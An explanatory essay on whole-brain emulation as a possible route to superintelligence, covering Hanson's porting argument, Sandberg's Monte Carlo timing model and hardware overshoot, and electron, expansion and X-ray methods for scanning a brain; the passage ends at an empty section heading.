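# Whole-brain emulation and copyable minds as a gradual route to superintelligence

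## What is a brain emulation, and how could it lead to superintelligence?

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain that reproduces the brain's behaviour by reproducing its parts. A good enough model of a person's brain would think and act as that person does, with the same memories, attitudes and skills. Nobody has made one of a human or any other animal. According to the memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the most advanced model of a whole animal in 2026 imitates the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. The model reproduces the worm's basic movements but cannot learn.

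Brain emulation comes up in debates about AI because an emulation would be software. Whoever had the file could copy it, pause it, store it or run it on a faster machine. Enough copies, or fast enough ones, might amount to a superintelligence, meaning a mind or an organised group of minds that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some writers have argued that this route would lead to superintelligence more slowly, and leave power more widely spread, than if one project built an AI from scratch.

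### Porting a mind

Brain emulation is usually introduced by comparing it to porting software, a comparison the economist Robin Hanson made in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). Programmers who port a program translate it piece by piece for a new language or a new kind of machine. They have to know the original language, but not why the program works. Hanson proposed treating a brain the same way. Neuroscientists would learn how each kind of small unit (a synapse, a cell, perhaps a cluster of cells) changes state in response to the units around it. They would then take one brain apart, record the state and connections of every unit, and simulate them all on a computer. If the model of each unit is "good enough", Hanson argued, the simulation should respond to the world as the original brain did, even though nobody involved could explain how a brain produces a sentence or a plan.

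AI built from scratch is machine intelligence that people program or train instead of copying it from a brain. Hanson likened this to rewriting the software from a blank page. The brain is among the most complex systems known, so writing software to equal it might take much longer than building a computer of equal power. In the meantime, someone could copy an existing brain's software onto such a computer. This argument depends on AI being hard to build from scratch, a condition Hanson stated in the heading "If A.I. Is Hard".

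The contrast between porting a brain and writing AI software leaves out training. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, that massive amounts of hardware could, to some extent, substitute for mathematical insight. Large language models have since borne this out. Their makers do not understand in detail how they work, just as Hanson's porters would not understand the brain they copied. Hanson expected emulations first because people do not know how intelligence works, but that ignorance has held AI back much less than his argument required.

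Comparing emulation to porting a program also slightly overstates what neuroscientists know. A programmer has a manual for the old language, while neuroscientists are still working out the equivalent for the brain. In their technical roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) accept that an emulation needs only a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. They add that researchers would still need some understanding of function to know which data to collect and whether the emulation was running properly.

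### Copying causes instead of words

A chatbot that talks like somebody is not an emulation of that person. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) give the example of a language model trained on one person's diary. The model can convincingly reproduce the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary holds too little information to determine what the writer's brain was like, so a language model can be wrong about what the diarist would do next even if it is far better than the diarist at mathematics.

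Sandberg and Bostrom define the distinction mathematically. A brain has state x(t) at time t, inputs I and outputs O. One rule gives its next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and another gives its behaviour, O(t) = g(x(t)). A computer model has its own state X(t) and rules F and G. The model *simulates* the brain if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, for the same inputs and a similar starting state. It *emulates* the brain if, in addition, F is the same rule as f under a one-to-one mapping between the model's states and the brain's. The diary model might get O right on familiar questions using an F that has nothing in common with f.

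Strictly, no model of a brain could pass even the simulation test for long. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that a system of just three neurons can be chaotic, so the smallest initial difference between model and original grows until the two behave differently. They suggest comparing the model's error with the noise that a living brain tolerates anyway. If the error is smaller, anything the model does is something the original might have done. An emulation would therefore soon differ in detail from its template, the scanned person from whom it and all its copies descend, but it would still be an emulation.

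### Scanning, modelling and computing

In The Conversation, Bostrom outlines how a dead brain could be emulated. Technicians would freeze or vitrify it, cut it into thin slices and scan the slices with an array of microscopes. Image-recognition software would trace the cells from slice to slice and extract a connectome, a map of all the brain's neurons and the synapses that join them. Modellers would combine the map with mathematical models of how each type of neuron behaves, and a very large computer would run the result.

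Emulating a brain takes three technologies. Scanning has to capture the structure of a whole brain. Brain modelling has to turn the images into working parts and reproduce plasticity, the changes in synapses and wiring by which a brain learns and remembers. Computing has to hold the finished model in memory and run it at a useful speed. Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work slightly differently, counting the recording of activity in living brains as a separate capability, because how strongly or quickly cells respond cannot be determined from a wiring diagram alone. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the order in which the technologies mature affects how much warning the world would get.

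### How much detail is enough

The hope is to emulate a brain without copying it atom by atom. This would be possible if there were a level of detail below which events affected larger ones only through a few summary quantities, a property Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Ordinary computers have this property, so a program can emulate an old games console by reproducing the bits in its memory and the operations on them, while ignoring the voltages in its chips. Turbulent water lacks it, and nobody can predict the large swirls without following the small ones. Sandberg and Bostrom say that emulation would be infeasible if brains turned out to be like turbulence in this respect.

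"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" ranks the possible levels of detail for an emulation on an eleven-level scale, from broad functional modules to quantum interactions. Lower on the scale, the parts are easier to understand but simulating them takes far more computation. In an informal poll at a workshop in Oxford in 2007, answers centred on levels 4 to 6. Level 4 is a network of spiking neurons with changeable synapses. Level 5 adds the ion channels and voltages of the cell membranes, and level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules. Two participants thought a coarser model might do, and two thought early emulations might have to include protein complexes. The poll is weak evidence, since it was informal and the participants had all come to a meeting about emulation. The physicist Richard Jones has argued that the project is hopeless because a model would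 have to go down to molecules. Seventeen years after the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues still list which biological details matter as unresolved.

In the web edition of their report, Zanichelli and colleagues reserve the term "minimal brain emulation" for a model that covers nearly all the neurons, follows an accurate map of the synapses, includes a variety of cell types, represents each neuron as at least a simple spiking point, and has fine enough time resolution to track the spikes. These are minimum requirements, and a model that meets them can still be a poor likeness of the brain.

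An emulation must meet a much higher standard to lead to superintelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of success start with a parts list and a complete scan. The later levels are, in order, a model that merely wakes and sleeps like a brain, one with the full human range of behaviour and learning, one that is recognisably a particular individual, and one that can fill a human job. A fixed-synapse model, whose connection strengths never change, can react but cannot learn, so it would fall well short of filling a human job. In The Conversation, Bostrom wrote that he expected "a distorted human-ish mind" to arrive before any faithful copy.

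### Speed, number and quality

Bostrom's book divides the ways a mind could exceed ours into three types, and *Superintelligence 5*, another instalment of the reading guide, summarises them.

A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, only much faster. An emulation's speed is naturally measured against real time, at which it does one second of thinking per second of clock time. In a passage reproduced on organism.earth, Bostrom imagines an emulation running at ten thousand times that speed, reading a book in a few seconds and writing a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that speed amount to about four and a half years of thought, which is long enough to write a thesis.

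A *collective superintelligence* is a large number of smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system. Adding members or organising them better can improve it, and it does best on work that divides into parallel parts. Adding minds does not have the same effect as speeding one up. In the reading guide's example, a person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would. But a group can combine different knowledge and approaches, which a single fast mind may lack.

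A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that no number of humans could do in practice, however long they took. The usual analogy is the difference between humans and other animals.

Emulations would provide the first two forms with little extra work, since faster hardware would increase their speed and copying would increase their number. As Hanson noted, a copy could start work without first being raised to adulthood or trained for its profession. Quality would be harder to improve, because that takes an understanding of how the mind works, which porting doesn't require. Bostrom argues that each form could eventually lead to the others. For example, a large population of fast emulations could do the research that produces a better kind of mind.

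The same scheme fits AI built from scratch, with one difference concerning number. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that identical AI systems can share what they learn directly, by averaging the adjustments each makes to its internal settings. Copies of an emulation start out identical but drift apart as their experiences differ. Nothing in the porting recipe would let them pool what they had learned, so they would have to talk to each other, as people do.

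### Gradual and distributed

The argument that emulation is a gentler route to superintelligence contains two claims. The first is that the transition would be *gradual*, with enough time and visible steps for institutions to respond before it is over. The second is that it would be *distributed*, with no single project, firm or state gaining lasting control over the rest. Either claim can be true without the other, as two hypothetical cases show.

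A gradual transition to superintelligence could still leave one state in control of the outcome. Suppose one government owns the only plant that can scan a human brain. Its first emulation runs at a hundredth of real time and costs more than an aircraft carrier. Over the next thirty years, the cost falls and the speed rises, while newspapers report every step and diplomats argue about treaties. But the government keeps sole control of the scans, and by the end its emulations design better chips and weapons than the rest of the world combined.

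Now suppose that computers have been powerful enough for years, thousands of brain scans are in public archives, and only good models of the cells are missing. In March, a university group publishes those models. By midsummer, firms in forty countries are each running millions of emulations, and the change is over before legislatures or any other institutions have responded. No firm can dominate the others, because they all have the same scans and models and can rent similar computers.

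Hanson's position is closer to the midsummer case than one might expect from the best-known defender of the view that power would stay dispersed. The 1994 essay predicts "a sharp transition" that begins on the day when investors can make money from emulations. A dispersed outcome also doesn't depend on emulation in particular. In a later research proposal, hosted by Open Philanthropy, Hanson set out to analyse a world with many centres of power and listed emulations as only one kind of AI that might reach human level first.

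### Consciousness and identity

The case that emulations could lead to superintelligence doesn't depend on whether an emulation feels anything, or on whether it is the same person as its template. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, treats these as separate questions, and one can answer no to both and still expect emulations to design chips and run companies. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) maintains that consciousness belongs to living matter and cannot be copied, but takes no position on whether a technological singularity will happen. The case does depend on emulations behaving like the people they were copied from. An employer who copies a careful engineer ten thousand times is counting on ten thousand careful engineers, and every forecast of how emulations would bargain, quarrel or stay loyal relies on experience with humans. The philosophical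 questions do affect who would volunteer, since somebody who regards a destructive scan as death may well refuse one, but a few volunteers could be copied into a large number of emulations.

### Chronology

Hanson's 1994 essay in the magazine *Extropy* set out the porting comparison and most of the economics that later writers have debated. A detailed technical treatment did not come until 2008, when Sandberg and Bostrom turned the results of the Oxford workshop into their roadmap. They left the social and philosophical questions for later.

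In November of that year Hanson discussed the social questions online with Carl Shulman and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers on the risks of advanced AI. Hanson described a race among emulation projects in which the leader would be perhaps a year ahead and could not take over the world. Shulman replied that copies of a few loyal people could form a cartel more cohesive than any in history. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make emulations thousands of times cheaper to run without also learning how to make them smarter.

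Hanson expanded the scenario into his first book, *The Age of Em*, in 2016. In a review for Econlib that year, the economist Bryan Caplan was willing to grant the technology but complained that Hanson's reasoning from it was not rigorous. The preface to the 2025 State of Brain Emulation Report estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on emulation. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a human emulation as "likely a few decades away".

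## Why might the transition be gradual, and what would make it sudden?

Hanson's post "Emulations Go Foom", written during his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky and Shulman, follows emulations from the first hopeful investors to a transformed economy. Hanson argued that emulations would arrive through ordinary business competition, with many rivals close behind the leader, rather than through "foom", the debaters' word for an AI improving itself very quickly. The post and its replies appear in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

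### From the first investors to a new growth rate

An emulation has little commercial value if, after allowing for its speed, it costs more to run than any human's wage. Exclusive rights to one that undercuts most wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. Hanson thought society might gain from spending even a trillion dollars on a project with a 1% chance of success, but that nobody who controlled a trillion dollars would believe in it. In the scenario, dozens of groups try once a 1% chance costs less than a billion dollars. At those odds, a billion-dollar attempt breaks even on average if success is worth $100 billion, far less than the prize Hanson had in mind.

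Most of these projects fail within a decade because few investors tolerate ten years of losses, but later teams learn from their mistakes. The teams put fidelity ahead of cost, because a cheap model is useless if it doesn't work. Eventually one team makes an emulation that can hold a conversation and is clearly sane and cooperative, though it may be far too expensive to sell.

The leading team then tries many shortcuts to make the simulation cheaper, checking each time that the emulation has stayed sane. Hanson expected the team to cut costs by several orders of magnitude quite easily and then to find further savings much harder. A few insights would bring large gains, but most progress would come from many small improvements. Meanwhile, information leaks to competitors, so the team that makes the first emulation may not be the first to sell one, and the first seller may not end up with the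 lowest costs.

Emulations start to sell when they cost substantially less than human workers in some profession whose members are available for scanning. Even then, it takes months or years for regulators to decide whether to approve the product, sellers to work out how to market it, and customers to reorganise their businesses around it.

Once emulations are common, their owners assign the fastest ones to the most valuable problems, such as improving emulation software and computer chips, and the whole economy grows faster. Hanson expected growth to settle at a new, faster rate, as it had after farming and industry arrived, because people make the easy improvements first. The new rate might last only a few years before growth sped up again or ran into ultimate limits.

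This is an economist's reasoning about how firms and investors behave, and the sums and intervals are not based on measurements. In reply to critics, Hanson also stated a large assumption, that the scenario contains emulations and no other form of machine intelligence.

### Four reasons for delay

Four different things could slow the transition, and they act at different times.

Animal emulations would probably come before human ones. A mouse has about a thousandth as many synapses as a human, a cat about 3% and a macaque about 14%. If the cost of running an emulation rises in proportion to its synapses and computing prices halve every two years, a given budget would pay for a mouse emulation about 20 years before a human one, a cat about 10 years before, and a macaque almost 6 years before. Developers would also have reason to start with animals because a detailed scan destroys the brain,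 so a team that failed to record an important molecule could not scan that brain again. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* therefore predicts at least one complete mouse brain before any human one. Zanichelli and colleagues want validated emulations of the roundworm, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly before anyone attempts a mammal, partly because investors would need that encouragement to fund a mammalian project.

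High cost would slow the adoption of human emulations. On the memo's estimate, running one in real time on today's hardware would cost about $40,000 an hour, compared with $200 for a senior knowledge worker. An emulation would displace nobody at that price, and if the cost halved every two years, it would take about 15 years to match the worker's. Governments would have those 15 years to prepare, already knowing that emulation works.

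Employers would also need time to find a use for emulations. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that jobs differ from one workplace to the next and that people learn most of a job by watching and working with colleagues. A fast emulation could read the manuals quickly, but it would still have to learn the rest from humans working at human speed. Machines and procedures would also suit human speed, so paying for faster hardware would often be a waste. This obstacle would slow the start of the transition more than the end, because as emulations spread, more of them would work mainly with each other and could all agree to run faster.

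The last reason for a gradual transition is that nobody would understand the emulations' code. Hanson's (2012) Singularity Summit talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, treated an early emulation as a "big opaque black box". Its owner could choose whether to run it, but could not merge it with another emulation or extract the part that plays music. The emulation also could not rewrite itself into something better. Hanson made this assumption to keep the analysis simple and to describe an early period, and allowed that later periods might be different.

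Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could vastly reduce the computing an emulation needs without learning to improve it, and this is also an objection to the idea that emulations would remain black boxes. Hanson replied that the reduction was relative to a first emulation that would probably contain far more detail than it needed. That answers part of the objection. According to the memo, a neuron model with many compartments takes roughly a hundred times as much computing as a simple one. If a team swapped in the simple model and the emulation stayed sane, the team would have cut the computing needed about a hundredfold without learning anything about how the mind works. Once the surplus detail was gone, though, further reductions would require the sort of understanding Yudkowsky meant, which would also let the team improve the emulation.

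### "A sharp transition"

Hanson's 1994 essay called the same change "a sharp transition", and he has never given up that view. *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015) describes history as a series of long ages of steady growth, each giving way to the next in less time than the economy had previously taken to double. If the pattern holds, the next change will take less than a decade, and afterwards the economy will double every month or faster. The summary of Hanson's workshop talk *What If Cheap Emulations?* (2023) also gives a transition of less than a decade.

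The two descriptions are mostly compatible because they rest on different comparisons. By Hanson's figure, the world economy now doubles about every 15 years, so a transformation that takes less than ten years is abrupt by historical standards. It is still slow compared with a single AI that far surpasses the rest of the world in one burst of self-improvement.

They also cover different periods. The 2008 post includes the years of failed projects and cost-cutting, while the 1994 essay is mainly about what follows once emulations are profitable. In between, the cost of an emulation falls below a human worker's wage. Even if the cost falls smoothly, demand for emulations jumps at that point. An emulation that costs twice as much as a lawyer changes little in the market for lawyers, but when it costs half as much, law firms can order as many copies as they have work for.

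Hanson's scenario gives institutions time to respond before emulations go on sale, provided the first one is expensive and its makers don't keep it secret. It is much harder to see how institutions could keep up afterwards. If the economy doubled every month, it would grow about 4,000-fold in the year it might take to pass a law, which is as much growth as 180 years would bring at today's pace. Institutions staffed by humans would not keep up, but those staffed by very fast emulations might, because Hanson observed that such emulations would experience even weekly doubling as a stable world.

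In the 1994 essay, Hanson also argued that if politicians delayed emulation, computers would keep improving in the meantime. The supporting technologies would then be more mature when emulation came, so the change might be more sudden and the risk of military and social instability greater. He concluded that it would be better to hurry. Later writers developed this idea more than any other in the essay.

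### Sandberg's model

Twenty years later Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, built a model in which the timing of each technology could vary. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) uses a standard technique for problems with many uncertain quantities. A computer draws a random value for each quantity and calculates the result, then repeats this 100,000 times to produce a distribution of results.

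Each run first draws the level of detail an emulation needs, usually near level 5 (ion channels and membrane voltages) on the roadmap's scale. This level determines the computing power required, C. The run then draws a computing budget, B, between a million and a billion dollars, with every factor of ten equally likely, and a curve for M(t), the computing power that a dollar buys in year t. Sandberg fitted these curves to historical data collected by Koh and Magee and made them level off, since physics must eventually stop the improvement. Hardware is ready in the first year when M(t) × B reaches C.

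The other two dates depend on when serious research begins, which Sandberg placed at random within the following 30 years. Scanning succeeds about ten years after that, with a standard deviation of ten years. Neuroscience, meaning the knowledge needed to turn a scan into a running model, gets a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years. Emulation arrives when the slowest of the three is ready:

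T(emulation) = max(T(hardware), T(scanning), T(neuroscience))

The limiting technology is whichever of hardware, scanning and neuroscience is ready last. Among the simulation runs in which emulation arrived, the median date was 2064, and half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% came before 2040. Hardware was the limiting technology in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

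Sandberg then repeated the exercise with the same assumptions about brains but a different record of computing prices, compiled by the economist William Nordhaus. The median moved only to 2059, but hardware now came last in just 32% of cases, scanning in 17% and neuroscience in 51%. Replacing the curve that levels off with a plain exponential moved the median to 2115, and hardware usually came last.

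The reversal between the two datasets can largely be explained by the runs that the shares leave out, in which computing never becomes good enough for emulation. These make up 20% of all runs with Koh and Magee's data and 51% with Nordhaus's. Counting them as cases where hardware was the obstacle brings hardware's share to about 65% with Koh and Magee's data and 67% with Nordhaus's. The datasets therefore give similar estimates of how often computing is the obstacle, but different estimates of how often it eventually becomes good enough.

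The dates and percentages are unreliable forecasts. Sandberg advised readers to take them "with a great deal of salt" and described the inputs as "the author's own guesses". The neuroscience input is the weakest, because estimating how long a research problem will take requires comparing it with similar problems, and Sandberg doubted that anyone could identify those until this one was largely solved. The model also assumes that a solution exists.

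Even the computing projections, which rest on data, span a huge range. Sandberg's 90% interval for 2100 runs from about 10^9 to 3 × 10^46 million instructions per second per dollar. The upper figure would take about 300 kilograms of matter per dollar, even at the physical limit Sandberg cites of about 10^50 bits per second per kilogram. The useful part of the model is its rule that the slowest technology determines when emulation arrives, because the amount of warning depends on which technology is slowest.

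### How much warning each technology gives

If sufficient computing power is the last requirement to be met, neuroscientists can already turn a scan into a working model and lack only a large enough computer. They can demonstrate the method on small animals before they can emulate a human brain. Anyone can estimate from computing prices when a human emulation will become affordable. Sandberg expected plenty of warning in this case.

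The need for electricity might also make the transition more gradual. In most of Sandberg's runs, the first emulation needs far more power than a living brain, and in some it needs more than the world's current electricity production. The model leaves out the cost of this power. If Sandberg had included it, some early emulations would have arrived later or stayed rare for longer.

If neuroscience is the last requirement to be met, human emulation may arrive without warning. Sandberg describes a field that seems to make no progress for so long that governments stop watching it, and then has a breakthrough. Emulating animals first would also give less warning in this case. A mouse comes long before a human when computing is the obstacle, because its brain is so much smaller. But if the obstacle is a missing rule for how synapses change, much of the same rule would apply to both. Once someone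 finds it, and if computers and scanners are already good enough for a human brain, a human emulation could follow the mouse as soon as the team finishes its tests.

Even if neuroscience determines when emulation arrives, the arrival need not be a complete surprise, because brain modelling may advance gradually, one cell type or small animal at a time. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the first standard benchmarks for predicting a brain's future activity from its wiring and past recordings. Outsiders could use scores on such tests to see progress they would otherwise miss, but the field does not yet have agreed criteria for judging a whole emulation.

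In Sandberg's runs, scanning is the technology that least often arrives last. If scans were still scarce when everything else was ready, a few people might become the templates for a very large number of emulations. That would affect who gets copied, and so how widely power is spread, more than how fast the change comes.

### Overshoot

Overshoot is the number of human-level emulations that a million dollars of computing can run when the first one becomes possible. Sandberg chose a million dollars because an emulation at about that price would start to compete with human workers. As a formula:

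overshoot = $1,000,000 ÷ price of the computing for one emulation

Suppose an emulation becomes possible as soon as a billion dollars buys enough computing to run it. The overshoot is 0.001. Now suppose the computers reach this point before the brain models are ready, and computing prices halve every two years until they are.

| Years of waiting for brain models | Price of computing for one emulation | Overshoot |
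|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 0.001 |
| 10 | $31 million | 0.03 |
| 20 | $980,000 | about 1 |
| 30 | $31,000 | 33 |
| 40 | $950 | about 1,000 |

If emulation works as soon as a government or a very large company can afford the computing for it, the world starts with a single emulation, and about 20 years pass before emulations compete with ordinary workers. If it first works 20 years later, emulations compete from the start. If it first works 40 years later, the billion dollars that would once have paid for one emulation pays for about a million. The owner could also use some of that computing to run fewer emulations faster, as far as a brain's work can be divided among many processors.

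The result is sensitive to how fast prices fall. If they halve every four years instead of every two, a 40-year wait gives an overshoot of only about 1.

In Sandberg's hardware-limited runs, overshoot always lies between 0.001 and 1, because emulation arrives in the year when the project's budget of between a million and a billion dollars just covers the computing. When neuroscience or scanning comes last, the model puts no upper limit on overshoot. Most results in the densest part of the distribution were below 1,000, but the most extreme quarter reached several billion and the most extreme tenth reached 10^16. At 10^16, one dollar buys enough computing for ten billion emulations, more than the number of people alive. Such results require a brain that is unexpectedly simple to simulate and a very late breakthrough, and Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take them.

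More efficient software lowers the cost of an emulation just as cheaper hardware does, which is a problem for Hanson's scenario. Code that needs a thousandth of the computation would turn an overshoot of 0.001 into a population of emulations at a million dollars each, as would 20 years of falling hardware prices. Hanson expected savings of about that size to come easily. If the leading team found them within two years of its first success, the high initial cost would give two years of warning instead of 20. A hardware-limited arrival is therefore gradual only if the first emulation wastes little computation, or if the waste is hard to remove.

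### Early and soft, or late and sharp

The idea of overshoot came from an older argument about AI. Several writers had reasoned that cheap computers as powerful as a brain would soon exist, that software to match would follow within a couple of decades, and that human-level AI would therefore arrive before 2060. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Shulman and Sandberg asked what would happen if the software took longer. Sandberg summarised their answer in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010).

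If hardware is what holds AI back, researchers will build the first human-level AI as soon as the biggest computer they can afford can run it. They will have little computing power to spare for extra copies, so machine intelligence will at first grow no faster than hardware. Suppose instead that researchers lack an insight, and computers improve for decades while they look for it. When someone finds it, there will already be enough hardware to run many copies or very fast ones. The post's term for this surplus is "hardware overhang".

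An early arrival should therefore be fairly smooth and a late one sharp. A late, smooth arrival is hard to defend, since it would require progress in computing to stall or the new software to need an extreme amount of computing power. Many people find that outcome the most comfortable to believe in, because it would mean they don't have to do anything now. The post warns that most societies would be unprepared for a sharp arrival, which would reward whoever moved first and skimped on safety.

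*Why early singularities are softer* argued that software was the harder part, because computing power had grown a billionfold since 1970 without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. Insights also seemed to come in sequence, so ten thousand people working for a year would probably achieve less than a thousand working for ten. For AI, the success of large language models has since weakened the premise that software is the harder part.

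If hardware is the limiting technology, the case for a gradual transition is stronger for emulations than for AI built from scratch. Training a large model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so a company with just enough hardware to train a model can then run many copies of it on the same machines. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* predicts that, soon after AI can do all the work of AI research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. An emulation needs no such training run, because the person whose brain was scanned has already done the learning over a lifetime. The computer that runs the first emulation may therefore have no room for a second.

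Sandberg suggested in his post that if AI seemed likely to come late and suddenly, researchers could try to bring about emulation first by working harder on scanning and neuroscience while computing was still expensive. He added that this might fail because neuroscientists could get stuck, just as AI researchers had, and emulation would then arrive late with an overhang of its own.

### Which technology looks slowest now

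In 2014 Sandberg estimated when hardware would be able to run an emulation, counting only the processing it would need. He assumed that memory would be sufficient many years before processing was. Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory and the speed of the connections between chips are now the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains, ahead of raw processing power. Sandberg's dates are therefore based on the wrong bottleneck.

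The same report treats a shortage of data as a deeper problem than any of the hardware limits. Researchers very rarely have a wiring map and activity recordings from the same animal, and they cannot yet work out what a circuit does from its structure alone. The memo on the AI transition identifies the rules by which synapses change over hours and days as the critical uncertainty, and leaves open whether working out these rules or scanning the brain would take longer. Neither source expects computing hardware to be the last obstacle, which makes it more likely that emulation will arrive in the way that gives the least warning.

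Computing is currently too expensive for a sudden transition. Even if a brain scan and perfect brain models appeared tomorrow, a million dollars would rent enough chips to run one emulation for only about 25 hours. But according to the memo, neither scanning nor brain modelling is close to ready for a human brain, so computing prices have time to fall. If they halve every two years for 30 years, an emulation that would now cost $40,000 an hour will cost about $1.20, and the first one will cost less than almost every worker in the rich world. If they halve every four years, it will cost about $220 an hour, close to the price of the senior knowledge worker in the memo's comparison.

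## Can a whole human brain be scanned in enough detail?

Nobody has yet scanned the whole brain of a mammal finely enough to trace its wiring. Researchers have done it for a worm and fruit flies, and their methods should in principle work on human tissue. The human brain is harder to scan because it has tens of millions of times the volume of a fly's. The price of a scan also matters to the argument about superintelligence, because an expensive scan would be hard to carry out unnoticed and few people would ever get one.

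### What a scan must record

A scan has to show which neurons connect to which. The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's output, are about 50 nanometres wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and an axon can run from the top of the brain to the lower spine. A synapse is 200 to 800 nanometres across, with a gap of 20 to 30 nanometres between the two cells. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a scan needs voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres on each side to resolve all this. At 20 nanometres, a human brain contains about 1.5 × 10^20 voxels, roughly the number of pixels in a map of the Earth's surface at two millimetres per pixel.

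The tracing also has to be almost error-free. At that resolution, an axon one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images. If the software loses the axon in one of them, it assigns every synapse beyond that point to the wrong neuron or to none.

Modellers also need to know what each connection does. The size of a synapse is a rough guide to its strength, and the shape of a neuron suggests its type. Shape gives little information about a neuron's receptors, the proteins that detect chemical signals from other cells, or its ion channels, which determine how readily it fires. Gap junctions, which link some neurons electrically, are only about 2 nanometres wide and easy to miss. Nobody knows how much of this detail an emulation needs, so a team scanning a human brain would have good reason to record more than it expected to use.

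### Slicing the brain for electron microscopes

Nearly every connectome so far comes from electron microscopy. Technicians kill the animal and pump chemicals through its brain to preserve the tissue's structure. They then remove the brain and stain it with osmium or another heavy metal to make the cell membranes visible. Some laboratories cut the tissue into slices about 30 to 40 nanometres thick and carry them to the microscope on a tape. Others image the face of a block of tissue, then remove a thin layer with a knife or an ion beam to expose the next one.

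Software aligns the images, outlines the cells in each and joins the outlines into three-dimensional neurons. People then proofread the result, looking for neurons that the software has wrongly split or merged.

The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once. They can reach 3.6 billion voxels a second in bursts, but over months of use, with pauses to change samples and make repairs, they average 100 to 200 million. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that 20 of these machines, each averaging 200 million voxels a second, would take about four years to image a mouse brain. No such scan has been done, although the 2026 memo on emulation and the AI transition describes it as though it had.

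Slicing the brain for imaging is a large job in itself. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) describes an automated cutter that produces about 4,000 slices a day, each about a square millimetre in area. If each slice is 40 nanometres thick, a mouse brain makes 12.5 million slices of that area and a human brain makes 30 billion. With blades that cut slices nine times the area, 200 cutters would still take more than 11 years to slice a human brain. A torn or missing slice interrupts every fibre that passed through it.

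Electron microscopes also produce grey images with very little chemical information. A modeller can see a synapse and its size, but usually not which receptors it contains.

### Swelling the brain for light microscopes

Light microscopes are cheaper and can show different molecules in different colours, but they blur anything finer than about 250 nanometres. Expansion microscopy, introduced in 2015, gets round this by enlarging the tissue. Technicians chemically preserve a piece of brain 50 to 70 micrometres thick and form a gel throughout it, like the absorbent material in nappies. They treat the proteins so that the tissue can stretch evenly, then add water to make the gel swell. With further rounds of gel and water, one protocol enlarges the tissue about 24-fold in every direction within four or five days. A feature 15 nanometres wide becomes 360 nanometres wide, which an ordinary laboratory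 microscope can resolve.

Antibodies carrying fluorescent dyes can mark chosen proteins. LICONN, a method that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, uses such antibodies to label excitatory synapses, inhibitory synapses and gap junctions. Its developers traced neurons in mouse cortex about as accurately as electron microscopists do. But they imaged only a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of tissue, which took six and a half hours.

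Swelling tissue 24-fold in each direction multiplies its volume by 13,824, and the microscope has to image all of it. A human brain enlarged that much would be over 3.5 metres long, so technicians would have to cut it into blocks. Collins and colleagues report that nobody can reliably do this without losing tissue at the cuts, either before or after the swelling. The gel can also swell unevenly or tear during handling. These may be ordinary engineering problems, but nobody has tried the method on anything close to a human brain.

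### Why the brain does not survive

Electron microscopy and expansion microscopy both destroy the brain. They begin by fixing the tissue, which is fatal. Electron microscopy also requires slicing the tissue or milling it away, because electrons cannot form a useful image deep inside it. In expansion microscopy, the gel and the treatment of the proteins also end all biological activity.

X-rays can image thicker samples and leave them in one piece. But researchers also use dead tissue for X-ray imaging this detailed, and a dose strong enough to show small structures damages the tissue. One X-ray consortium plans to image a whole human brain at a resolution of 300 nanometres and hopes eventually to scan 0.2 cubic millimetres a second. At that speed, a human brain would take about 70 days. The images would show where cells lie and where the long fibres run, but not individual synapses. Swelling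 the tissue tenfold in each direction would sharpen the resolution to 30 nanometres, but it would also increase the volume a thousandfold, so the scan would take about 190 years on one X-ray source.

Scanning a living brain in comparable detail looks out of reach. The finest magnetic resonance images of a living brain have voxels about 100 micrometres on a side, and a cube that size holds a trillion voxels of 10 nanometres. Microscopes can resolve details of about one micrometre in living tissue, but only to a depth of about a millimetre, because tissue scatters light. Electrodes reach deeper, but they damage tissue on the way in and record a few thousand neurons at best. The memo argues more generally that a scan must get petabytes of information out of the head (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and that no known physical channel could carry that much without harming the tissue. These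 limits don't prove that a harmless scan is impossible, but ordinary improvements to existing scanners would not close so wide a gap.

Anyone whose brain was scanned would therefore have to be dead already or die in the process. In animal work, chemically fixing the brain is part of killing the animal. A team scanning a human brain would have to wait for a natural death and start before the tissue decayed, or find a volunteer and a government that allowed the procedure.

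### What researchers have mapped

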